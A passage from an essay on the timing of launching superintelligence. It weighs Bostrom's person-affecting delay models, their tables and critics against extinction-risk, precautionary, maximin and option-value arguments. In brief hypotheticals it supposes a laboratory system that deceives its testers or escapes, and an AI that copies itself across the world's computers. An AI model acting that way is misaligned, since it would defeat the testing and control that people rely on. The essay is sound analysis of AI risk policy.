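The left side is the risk that remains at time t. The right side doesn't depend on t or on the starting risk. People should therefore wait until the risk has fallen to that level and then launch, or launch immediately if it is already lower. Solving for t gives the best delay:

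t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If safety improves by 10 per cent a year, the right side of the condition is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19 per cent. The best delay is then about 8 months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and about 9.4 years if it starts at 50 per cent. In both cases, there is still roughly a one-in-five chance at launch that everyone will die.

At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. This would add about 27 years of expected life, plus the year itself. But each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year and missing a future that averages about 1,140 years, an expected loss of about 28 years. The gain and loss are equal, so there is no reason to wait longer. When the risk is 50 per cent, another year of waiting adds about 75 years of expected life and loses only about 18.

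In the example where an immediate launch carries a 50 per cent risk of extinction, launching at once gives people an average of 700 years of life and waiting 9.4 years gives them about 910. About a fifth of them die during the wait, but each person's chance of reaching the long life still rises from 50 to about 64 per cent. Waiting 50 years would cut the risk to below 0.3 per cent, but 71 per cent of those now alive would die before the launch, and the average would fall to about 430 years, less than from launching at once.

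Bostrom's results for other starting risks and rates of progress include these:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Never |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

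Waits are short when research is very fast, because most of the work is soon done, and there is often no wait when research is very slow, because delay achieves so little. Waits are longest when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but useful.

Some of these delays are less exact than they look. In the 8-month case, waiting adds less than one year to a life expectancy of about 1,120 years, so launching today would be almost as good.

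The simple timing model assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year before the launch, which would mean about 200 million deaths. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is only about 0.8 per cent of the world's 8 billion people a year. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths lie decades ahead, and a constant yearly rate brings many of them forward. With the lower rate, people starting from a 20 per cent risk should wait about 11 years instead of 8 months, and launch at a risk of about 6 per cent instead of 19. The correct wait would be a little shorter, since today's population will die faster as it ages. The 97 per cent result doesn't change, because it depends only on average lifespans. This correction makes launching much less urgent, though the model still favours doing so long before the risk has gone.

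### Impatience, caution and the worst off

Bostrom's first refinement accounts for impatience. Many people care less about years in the distant future than about the next few, and economists represent this with a yearly discount rate. At 3 per cent, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 present years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. Without any safety progress, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97 to 44 per cent.

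Bostrom says his refinements move the answers in predictable directions without overturning the basic result. That is fair when safety research is fast, since a 3 per cent discount rate hardly changes the optimal waits. It is less fair when research is slow. If risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the same rate changes the optimal choice in his model from launching now to waiting 29 years.

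If life after the launch is better as well as longer, the best launch date moves earlier again. If it were twice as good, and people still discounted at 3 per cent, the 29-year wait would shrink back to zero. But with safety improving by 10 per cent a year, people should not launch immediately at a risk above about 34 per cent, however good the future might be, because a better future makes dying in a botched launch a greater loss as well as dying before the launch.

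Bostrom then accounts for caution about risk. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. He models this with a curve from health economics, on which the value of a life grows more slowly than its length (in proportion to length raised to the power 0.74). Someone whose preferences fit this curve would refuse that coin flip, but would accept one that multiplied their remaining life by more than about 2.6 on heads. Many people would still refuse, so the curve may understate ordinary caution.

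Even so, it lengthens the waits. If safety improves by 10 per cent a year and life is twice as good after the launch, people starting from a 20 per cent risk should wait about a year instead of launching now, and those starting from 50 per cent should wait 8.4 years instead of 6.7. If safety improves by only 1 per cent a year, people starting from 50 per cent should wait 4.4 years and then launch at a 48 per cent risk.

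The best launch date also differs from person to person. Old and sick people may not live to see a safer launch, and poor or miserable people have less to lose, so Bostrom thinks they should generally want an earlier date than young, comfortable people. Many ethical theories give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, which would favor an earlier date. Bostrom says the younger populations of poor countries don't cancel this out, because their people can still expect fewer remaining years on average.

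Bostrom considers one view that would push the launch date back considerably, which is that a life of about seventy years is already full and further years add little. The old would then have little to gain from a launch, while the young could lose the decades they would normally expect. He rejects this view because he thinks illness and loneliness make people tire of old age, and a superintelligence might remove both. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life to spend the rest in excellent health.

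### A short pause at the end

The simple model assumes that people could launch at any time and that safety research improves at a steady pace. Bostrom drops both assumptions and divides the future into two phases. In the first, nobody can yet build a superintelligence, and researchers can only study weaker systems. In the second, a laboratory has a system it could launch, and researchers can test it directly and use it to help with the safety work.

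He expects a burst of progress at the start of the second phase, followed by diminishing returns. In his scenarios the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first 3.6 months, then 25 per cent for a year, then 5 or 10 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent from then on. The risk roughly halves in the first 1.3 years, while about 3 per cent of people die at the death rate he assumes. After that, the slower progress often isn't worth the deaths and the lost time.

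The best pause is therefore usually short. Suppose the first phase lasts five years and the risk falls by 5 per cent in each. Once the system exists, the best pause is about nine months if the risk started at 20 per cent, 1.3 years if it started at 50 per cent, and 5.7 years if it started at 99 per cent. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." If people in the same scenario could hurry through the first phase, he concludes that those starting from a risk of either 20 or 50 per cent should build the system at once and pause for 1.3 years before launching it.

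Bostrom's advice depends on a burst of safety progress during the pause, and he assumes its size rather than measuring it. Researchers may well learn more from the real system than from its predecessors. But in his model a superintelligence can cause the catastrophe only once people launch it, so keeping one in the laboratory adds no danger. If it could deceive its testers or escape, the pause would be risky too, and safety work done before anyone built it would be worth more. Bostrom does consider that the world might become more dangerous as the technology approaches, for example through new bioweapons. He models this by doubling the ordinary death rate, which shortens the pause.

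He also tests the opposite possibility, that ordinary medicine greatly reduces deaths before the launch. If the death rate fell to 1/1,400 as soon as the system existed, far fewer people would die during the wait. In a scenario with no first phase and an 80 per cent starting risk, the best pause grows from 6.3 to 18 years, or to about 34 years with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent. Commenters on the forum where he posted the paper complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. This is a real gap, because the case for hurrying depends on people having no other way to live much longer. Someone who expected effective treatments for ageing within thirty years would have much less reason to take the risk. A further variant, in which laboratories test the system and decide based on the results, also usually leads to a short pause.

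### Killing 97 per cent to save 3

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the risk in his models could stand for the expected fraction of people who die at the launch. One commenter responded with a hypothetical bargain that gives 3 per cent of humanity 1,400 more years of life by killing the other 97 per cent today. Almost everybody would find this bargain monstrous, but in the go/no-go model it is exactly equal to a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, because a person chosen at random has the same prospects in both.

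The commenter then argued that the gamble is worse than the bargain, because a failed launch ends humanity, whereas humanity goes on if the bargain's survivors have descendants. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore prefer the bargain, and if they reject the bargain, they should reject the gamble too.

Bostrom gave three answers. First, the go/no-go model shows only that launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk, not that the risk is acceptable. Second, killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the results were the same. Third, the bargain leaves a few people with enormous lives and everyone else with nothing, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes.

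His first answer is right about the number but doesn't remove the difficulty. The commenter replied that the same comparison applies to the later models, at whatever risk remains on the best date. If safety improves by 5 per cent a year from a starting risk of 50 per cent, the simple timing model has people launch at 32 per cent, although a few more decades of waiting would bring the risk close to zero. The equivalent bargain would kill about a third of humanity. The point about equality doesn't help much either, because the fact that a failed launch kills everyone equally hardly counts in its favour. The difference between killing people and letting technology advance is more promising, but it works best for onlookers, since a company that switches on a machine it believes has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting technology advance.

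The same commenter also tried a compromise in which living people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, this lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to almost 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. The short waits therefore depend on giving future generations no weight.

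### What people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom also misdescribes living people, because his models count how long and how good their lives are but leave out almost everything else they care about. Häggström doubts that an average person would accept a 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He expects that they would find the question absurd. He regards it as an especially reckless kind of paternalism to say that such people are confused about their real interests, and adds that Bostrom never mentions consent.

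Häggström's figure of 95 per cent comes from the least cautious part of Bostrom's paper. In the simplest timing model, people should launch at once at that risk only if waiting would make the launch little or no safer. When Bostrom discounts the future at 3 per cent, he concludes that people should never launch if the risk is 95 per cent and there is no safety progress. Häggström's broader point still stands, since even the cautious versions often involve risks of 20 per cent, which he thinks ordinary people would refuse.

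Bostrom allows for people's concern for each other. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. In the forum discussion he agreed that people also care about things his models omit, such as whether the world ends, but said that including this would require the separate study of extinction risk that he had set aside. The omission is large even on the person-affecting view, because if living people want humanity to continue, extinction frustrates a wish they have now, whether or not the interests of unborn people count.

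People disagree about how strong that wish is. One commenter noted that birth rates are falling, that voters rarely argue about the distant future, and that most participants in a survey by Schubert and colleagues did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Another replied that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead and that almost any politician would be appalled at humanity dying out childless but content. Bostrom said that governments follow no consistent moral theory but come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. These points suggest that people care about the future less than an impartial observer would, but more than the models allow. Even a modest concern can double the wait, as it did in the compromise with a tenth of life expectancy.

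### Averages in place of precaution

Bostrom asks readers of the paper not to dwell on its particular numbers, and says that the study from the impersonal point of view may never get done. He notes that nobody can simply choose the date, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. He therefore says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the forum discussion, he added that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or as the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some weight alongside other moral views and that its implications are worth working out.

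Häggström calls the restriction to living people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusions if anyone objects. Another critic predicted that people would quote the paper without its qualifications, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Philosophers often work out what a theory implies without endorsing it, and Bostrom has written several earlier papers from the impersonal point of view. But he states the surgery comparison unconditionally in his conclusions, although it fits only if the interests of future people don't count.

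The paper supports half of the symmetry objection. By Bostrom's count, waiting kills people too, and a permanent ban would lose more years of life than most launches would. The paper doesn't support the other half, that danger on both sides leaves people without guidance. The patient with heart disease could die with or without the operation, so a rule against risking death would forbid both options, yet patients and doctors routinely make such decisions by comparing the odds. Bostrom likewise replaces the rule against possible catastrophe with a comparison of averages, and his answers range from launching today to never launching.

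Bostrom's calculation needs a number for the chance that a launch would kill everyone, and another for how fast research would reduce that chance. Many defenders of precaution wrote their rules for situations in which nobody knows such numbers. Bostrom does not claim to know them, so he calculates results for starting risks from 1 to 99 per cent. A government that doesn't know where in that range the risk lies could use his tables to support almost any policy.

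## The case that extinction outweighs the losses of delay

Bostrom's short waits come from a model that gives no weight to future generations. An earlier paper of his counted them and reached almost the opposite conclusion. If humanity dies out, its potential future is lost permanently. If humanity postpones superintelligence by some decades, whoever is alive by then can still have it. People who die in the meantime miss it entirely, but humanity loses only a small part of a very long future. On this argument, both options may be dangerous, but the worst result of empowering superintelligence is irreversible and much worse than the losses from delay.

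### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) begins with an argument for hurrying. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so every year before humanity spreads through space wastes resources that could have supported people. He estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars. He supposes that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷, and that a simulated brain would have experiences like ours. The supercluster could then support about 10³⁸ human lives a century, so each second of delay loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. For readers who doubt that simulated minds are feasible, he also calculates the loss if each star supported 10 billion biological people, which is still more than ten trillion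 lives a second.

Bostrom argues that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety first, even though the losses from delay seem to give them an overwhelming reason to speed up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people can realistically cause last for years or decades, so whether humanity reaches that future matters far more than when. If the future lasts a billion years, one extra percentage point in the chance of having it is worth ten million years. Bostrom therefore concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years, and that a utilitarian can simplify the goal of maximizing well-being to "Minimize existential risk!"

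This changes the advice on when to launch. In the example from Bostrom's later paper in which the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, people launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19 per cent. By the 2003 reckoning, lowering that risk by one more percentage point would justify millions of years of further waiting. The conclusion doesn't require utilitarianism. Bostrom thinks it follows from any view that adds up what is good in people's lives without giving later lives much less weight.

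The figure of 10 million years depends on how safe humanity will be afterwards. If humanity faces a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction in every future year, it will last about 1,000 more years on average, and one percentage point of extinction risk is worth only about ten years. Someone who relies on the larger figure has to believe that the danger will mostly pass. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) traces such a belief to Derek Parfit, Carl Sagan and Toby Ord, who hold that we live in a "time of perils" during which civilization will either become secure or perish. A safe superintelligence might end such a period, so the people with most reason to wait for one also have a strong reason not to give it up permanently.

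Bostrom also considers the person-affecting view in the 2003 paper. If nobody alive at the time would live to see humanity settle other stars, extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then living. He regards that as a disaster of roughly the same order as poverty, hunger and disease, so avoiding it would be very important but would not override everything else. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that some of those people could live to enjoy such a future, they have an enormous amount to gain. They then have to balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first, and Bostrom says they should emphasize speed.

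Bostrom's two papers are therefore consistent. They differ in whose interests they count, and the early one already contains the reason the later one favors launching early. Häggström is wary of taking either calculation literally as a guide to policy. Bostrom wrote in a 2013 paper that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he would feel extremely uneasy if politicians acted on that claim, and he now says the same, more forcefully, of Bostrom's case for launching early. Someone can share his unease about both and still think that humanity's survival matters a great deal beyond the years that living people would lose.

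### A ban that need not last for ever

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building a superintelligence with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They want governments to outlaw advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. On the page *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* in the book's online supplement, they accept that some governments might be reckless enough to build a superintelligence anyway. They therefore think a treaty would need monitoring and strict enforcement, and they see some precedent in the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

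Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that superintelligence could do enormous good. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky recalls that he spent several years trying to bring it about as fast as possible before he recognized that a powerful system would not automatically share human aims. He calls "now or never" a false dichotomy, because people can take the time to do the job properly instead of rushing and losing everything. Bostrom notes that although the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose has no end date, they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the transition.

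So the go/no-go comparison, between launching today and never launching, doesn't describe what they want. For many individuals, though, the comparison is nearly accurate. A woman of 80 who has to wait fifty years for a safe superintelligence will never benefit from it, even if her great-grandchildren do.

People who think the danger is very high base most of their case for a ban on that estimate, and they don't need to give special weight to future generations. Bostrom's simple timing model counts only living people. In that model, if launching now carries a 99 per cent risk, it is worth waiting 15.9 years if safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, and nobody should ever launch if research achieves nothing. People with more moderate estimates need the argument that extinction is worse than the deaths it causes. Bostrom reports that some of them would want an indefinite moratorium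 even if the chance of annihilation were only one in ten.

### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reject weighing costs against benefits for one class of danger. They wrote about crops rather than AI, but they argue uncompromisingly that extinction is different in kind from other losses.

Taleb and colleagues call a loss ruin if whoever suffers it can never recover, as when a gambler loses his whole fortune or a species dies out. Small risks of ruin become serious when people repeat them. Someone who takes a one-in-ten-thousand risk once will almost certainly survive, but the chance of ruin is 63 per cent after 10,000 such risks and over 99 per cent after 50,000. The reasoning that makes one of these risks look acceptable also applies to the next, so Taleb and colleagues recommend treating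 any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

They also argue that extinction is an infinite harm, because they measure a harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts, and extinction lasts forever. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, while the gains from a technology are finite, so no gain can outweigh even a tiny risk of extinction.

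Taleb and colleagues avoid the paralysis Sunstein describes by applying the precautionary principle only to harm that could spread through a whole system, and they criticize him for failing to separate local harm from global ruin. In their view, regulators can weigh costs and benefits as usual when the harm is local, as with arsenic in drinking water or small amounts of nuclear power. Taleb and colleagues want severe limits on genetically modified crops because the plants can spread and interbreed beyond anyone's control. An AI system that could copy itself across the world's computers would resemble the crops more than nuclear power.

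Taleb and colleagues think it is a serious mistake to treat risks to one person's life like risks to civilization. People take deadly risks every day, for instance by crossing the road, but they argue that a pedestrian who steps out at the wrong moment does not cause everyone else to die, and that each human life has to end anyway. Bostrom's surgery analogy treats the two kinds of risk alike, although he would dispute that every life has to end within a century or so.

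Bostrom rejects the comparison between developing superintelligence and playing Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is unharmed. Taleb and colleagues compare growing genetically modified crops to prevent famine with urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty, and in their version whoever declines stays poor. They think hunger has safer remedies, such as turning less American corn into fuel. Ageing has no comparably proven remedy, so the benefit lost by delaying superintelligence is harder to dismiss.

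The first of three objections that weaken the ruin argument concerns evidence. Parrott Lab, a plant-science group at the University of Georgia, argues that the case against genetically modified crops ignores biological realities and uses formulas with little relevance to biology. Whether or not that is fair, a rule that forbids ruinous risks regardless of what is lost by avoiding them gives enormous power to whoever decides which risks count as ruinous.

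The second objection is that treating extinction as an infinite loss brings back the symmetry. Rendall (2017) points out in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, an early draft about climate policy, that if extinction were infinitely bad, every option would have an infinite expected loss, because every option carries some chance of extinction. Burning more fossil fuel might cause runaway warming, but cutting emissions might conceivably cause a depression, militarist governments and a nuclear war. Rendall therefore treats extinction as an enormous but finite loss. A small chance of it can still dominate a decision, but people have to compare how likely each option is to cause it.

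The third objection is that the risks of waiting also accumulate, since every year brings some chance of nuclear war or an engineered plague. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk and potential catastrophe*, an essay on Rupert Read's website, argues against people who want humanity to take risks on the way to an age of AI, on the grounds that continuing to take risky actions makes ruin certain. By the same reasoning, continuing to keep nuclear weapons makes ruin certain, whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

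Taleb and colleagues would reply that people should remove such dangers at their source. They say that adding a new intervention to ward off an old threat is dangerous, because in a complex world its side effects are likely to create new risks. Building a superintelligence to protect humanity from plagues would be a clear example. They are surely right that a remedy as powerful as superintelligence deserves more suspicion than a weaker one. But their preference for removal doesn't show that anyone will dismantle the weapons, and if nobody does, the yearly danger remains.

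Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) summarizes a model by the economist Charles Jones that weighs extinction against ordinary gains. In the model, people decide how long to leave an AI switched on. While it runs, the economy grows unusually fast, but each year brings a fixed chance of extinction. According to Bostrom, how long they should leave it on depends strongly on how quickly extra wealth loses value as people get richer. Someone who values only higher consumption will soon want to switch the AI off. The risk worth accepting rises greatly if the AI also reduces deaths from other causes, and someone who might gain centuries of life may tolerate far more danger.

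### State risk and transition risk

How long humanity should wait depends on how state risk compares with transition risk. State risk builds up each year, which is a reason to move sooner, while transition risk comes with the step itself, which is a reason to prepare for longer. Other projects, such as cooling the planet artificially, also involve both. Cooling might permanently reduce the dangers of climate change, but a botched attempt could cause a catastrophe.

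Binder's model, which the person-affecting one resembles, measures success by whether humanity survives. Suppose that b is the yearly chance that something other than superintelligence destroys humanity, while p₀ and r are, as before, today's launch risk and the rate at which research reduces it. If people launch after T years, the chance that humanity comes through both dangers is

S(T) = e^(−bT) × (1 − p₀e^(−rT))

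The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait and the second is the chance of surviving the launch. Write p for the risk that remains at time T. Waiting slightly longer raises the chance of a safe launch in proportion to rp/(1 − p), and lowers the chance of getting that far in proportion to b. The best date comes when the gain and the loss are equal:

rp/(1 − p) = b, which gives p = b/(b + r)

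Suppose the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, so that r is 0.105. If the state risk is 0.1 per cent a year, people should wait until the launch risk has fallen to about 0.9 per cent, which takes 29 years. If the state risk is 1 per cent a year, they should launch when the launch risk reaches 8.7 per cent, after about 8 years. The person-affecting model gives a wait of 8 months for the same starting risk and rate of progress. The table compares the two models for other starting risks.

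| Yearly chance of extinction while waiting | Launch once the risk falls to | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 38 years | 51 years | 59 years | 66 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 16 years | 29 years | 38 years | 44 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | None | 8 years | 17 years | 23 years |
| Person-affecting model | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 16 years |

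Nearly all of the difference between Bostrom and Binder comes from the yearly risk they put into formulas of almost the same form. Bostrom uses each person's chance of dying, which he sets at 2.5 per cent, while Binder uses humanity's chance of dying out. The second number can be far smaller, because people die every day without bringing extinction any closer.

Both launch dates involve a real sacrifice. With a state risk of 0.1 per cent, launching after 8 months gives humanity an 81 per cent chance of survival, and launching after 29 years gives it 96 per cent. But in Bostrom's simple model, about half of the people now alive would die during the longer wait, and the average remaining life of people now alive would fall from about 1,120 years to about 690.

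Even in Binder's model, humanity should not wait for ever. A state risk that never falls below some fixed level will eventually destroy humanity, so at some point any gamble on a launch becomes preferable. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year, waiting more than about 223 years is always worse than launching at once, however well the research goes, because by then humanity would have had more than a 20 per cent chance of dying out from something else.

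People can also reduce the state risk itself. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) recommends differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A lower state risk justifies a longer wait. In the example above, cutting it from 1 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent lengthens the best wait from 8 years to 29.

The best wait is shorter when a careless rival might launch first. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a rival launches its own system, and that this system has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone whenever it launches. With the state risk from other causes still at 0.1 per cent, the best wait falls from 29 years to about 10. A careful laboratory would then launch at a risk of about 7 per cent, because waiting longer would add more risk, mostly from the rival, than it would remove.

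Binder counts a government facing nuclear attack among the selfish actors who would accept a riskier launch than is best for humanity. He infers that publishing a safety technique could sometimes increase the danger. If the technique cuts the launch risk to 5 per cent, a frightened government may decide to launch, while somebody deciding for everyone would keep waiting. The danger would increase if a more careful developer could otherwise have launched first, at a lower risk.

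The model treats every successful launch as equally good and leaves out futures worse than extinction, in which a machine keeps people alive in misery. Including such futures would lengthen the wait if launching is more likely than waiting to cause them. The model also assumes that a successful launch permanently removes the state risk. If some danger of war or plague remained under a safe superintelligence, there would be less reason to hurry.

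### Gardiner's four conditions

Binder's dates, like Bostrom's, depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Gardiner's restricted version of maximin requires no probabilities, so it might support waiting where their models cannot, if the choice about superintelligence meets all four of his conditions.

One condition is that nobody can estimate the probabilities, or that any estimate is extremely insecure. Superintelligence probably meets it, because no one has launched such a system before and there is no record from which to calculate how often launches go wrong. But someone who says that the probabilities are unknowable cannot also cite the 29-year wait as evidence of how long to hold off.

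The condition that decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum is much harder to meet. If people wait, they can be sure of at most a life of ordinary length followed by an ordinary death. Someone who would give almost anything to live for centuries cares a great deal about gains above that minimum. So does anyone who adds up all future lives, since Bostrom's trillions of people around other stars would also be gains above it.

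Rendall adapts a case from Frank Jackson about a doctor whose patient has moderate acne. One drug will relieve the acne without curing it. Another has a 90 per cent chance of curing it and a 10 per cent chance of killing the patient. The doctor should prescribe the safer drug, even though the other will probably work better, because the patient can live perfectly well with a few spots. Bostrom's patient with heart disease, by contrast, will die within months without surgery, and so has good reason to care about more than the minimum. Anyone who applies Gardiner's condition to superintelligence has to decide whether ordinary human life is more like living with acne or with fatal heart disease.

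The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition in a way that is easier to satisfy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. Someone can then badly want a much longer life and still hold that no number of extra years would justify risking human extinction. Many people probably feel this way. They would feel it less strongly about extinction risks of one in a billion, which they accept whenever they allow a new kind of laboratory or aircraft, so even this reading seems to need a probability below which gains can justify the risk.

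A temporary wait also satisfies the condition better than a permanent ban. If superintelligence arrives safely in thirty years, today's children may still live to benefit, and later generations lose almost nothing. Most of the loss falls on people who are old or ill now. Under a permanent ban everyone loses the benefits, and it is much less plausible that people would care little about that loss.

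Gardiner also requires that the options maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes. Empowering a superintelligence meets this requirement because it might kill everyone. According to the encyclopedia, the condition makes sense only if the guaranteed minimum is itself acceptable. People have always known they would die and have mostly thought life worth having, so the minimum is acceptable in that sense. But it is not guaranteed. A homeowner who buys insurance, Gardiner's own example, has a contract that pays out if the house burns down, whereas people who decline to build a superintelligence have no comparable assurance that nuclear war or an engineered plague won't kill them anyway.

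The last condition, that the threats must be realistic, removes some of the dangers of waiting. Taleb and colleagues note that life has survived some three billion years of natural variation, which suggests that nature is very unlikely to destroy humanity in any particular century. An advocate of waiting could therefore set aside asteroids and supervolcanoes. There is no comparably long record of surviving human-made weapons, which have existed for only decades. To argue that maximin still favors waiting, the advocate has to show either that these weapons could not realistically kill everyone or that waiting includes some way to prevent this.

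Gardiner thought that disputes about climate policy were mostly about whether his conditions hold, rather than about the rule itself. The same is true of disputes about delaying superintelligence. Waiting is the natural choice for someone who would accept an ordinary life, cannot put a number on the risk and thinks that civilization can survive without superintelligence. Someone who doubts that civilization can survive without it has no safe option to fall back on, so Gardiner's rule does not apply.

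### When waiting can also end in extinction

Defenders of launching can therefore accept almost all of the case for waiting and still resist its conclusion. They can agree that extinction is final, that future generations matter and that no ordinary gain is worth the end of humanity, but point out that a nuclear war or an engineered plague during the wait might also end humanity. Since both launching and waiting risk extinction, we need to know which is more likely to lead to it before we can choose between them.

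Permanent stagnation might itself count as an existential catastrophe, depending on the definition. Bostrom defines an existential risk to include anything that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life. A ban meant to be temporary that never ended might do that, since a civilization that never built advanced technology might never leave Earth. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a narrower definition, under which a catastrophe has to kill everyone or permanently reduce the world's welfare to about zero, so stagnation at today's level would not count.

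The choice of definition matters a great deal to anyone who counts lives as Bostrom did in 2003. Ten billion people on Earth are one ten-trillionth of the biological people he thinks the supercluster could hold. By that count, a future in which humanity flourishes on one planet for as long as the planet lasts is almost as great a loss as extinction. I doubt that many people would accept this. Those who find it absurd have a reason to think that stagnation is far less bad than extinction, but also a reason to distrust the argument that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, because that argument counts lives the same way.

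In the example with the 29-year wait, humanity has a 96 per cent chance of survival if it waits and an 80 per cent chance if it launches at once. Even if a permanent ban would be as bad as extinction, waiting is still better as long as the chance of a pause becoming permanent is below about 17 per cent, so an objector would have to show that the chance is higher.

The danger from other causes would have to be very large to justify launching at once. With the same starting risk and rate of research, an immediate launch is best only if the state risk is at least 2.6 per cent a year. At that rate humanity would have an even chance of dying out within 26 years and only about a 7 per cent chance of lasting the century. If slower research cuts the launch risk by only 1 per cent a year, a state risk of about 0.25 per cent a year is enough to justify an immediate launch, and humanity would then have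 a 78 per cent chance of lasting the century without a superintelligence.

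## The case that waiting keeps the choice open

The simple timing models have people pick a launch date in advance and keep to it, whatever they learn before then. Real governments and laboratories can change their minds. They can withhold authority from a superintelligence this year and still grant it next year, but once they grant it, they may be unable to take it back. This gives a second reason to favour waiting, even for someone who doesn't think that extinction outweighs every other loss. It requires only that people can grant authority later, that they cannot take it back once granted, and that they will learn something useful in the meantime. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known *option value*.

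### Paying to keep a choice open

Economists first developed this argument for wild places. Suppose a power company wants to flood a valley for a dam, and nobody knows how much people will value the valley in twenty years. If the company waits, it can still build the dam later, but if it builds now and the valley turns out to matter a great deal, nobody can bring the valley back. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that efficient policy in such cases will generally restrict the activity to some extent. A planner who compares only the average benefits of building and preserving will build too often, because the comparison leaves out the value of deciding later with better information. Claude Henry reached a similar result independently in the same year. Neither argument assumes that people dislike risk, so even a planner who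 cares only about averages should give up some expected benefit to keep the valley.

Sunstein used this idea to build a version of the precautionary principle that could guide regulators, after arguing that the strong version forbids everything. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that when a harm would be irreversible, and regulators don't yet know how large or likely it is, they should be willing to accept the burdens of precaution now to keep the option of preventing it later. He calls this the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Unlike the strong principle, it avoids paralysis by letting regulators weigh the value of an option against the burdens of keeping it. Sunstein also warns that "irreversible" can be too broad a term, since time runs one way and even a wasted afternoon can't be recovered. The principle applies only to serious harms that would be enormously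 expensive or impossible to repair.

He adds a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. In its mildest form, regulators should give unlikely disasters their full weight, because people tend to neglect them. Stronger forms add a safety margin, like an insurance premium, and the strongest is close to maximin, for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. This principle doesn't settle the choice about superintelligence, because empowering and waiting could each lead to catastrophe. The irreversible-harm principle has a better chance of settling it, because it also covers what people can still do after they choose.

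### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much an option can be worth and when it stops being worth anything. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a superintelligence is safe, in which case empowering it is worth +100, and a 10 per cent chance that it is unsafe, in which case empowering it is worth −500. Never empowering it is worth 0. Empowering it now is worth, on average,

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

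Now suppose that people can wait at a cost of 10, and that waiting reveals which kind of system they have. They empower it if it is safe and shelve it if it is not, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 − 10 = 80.

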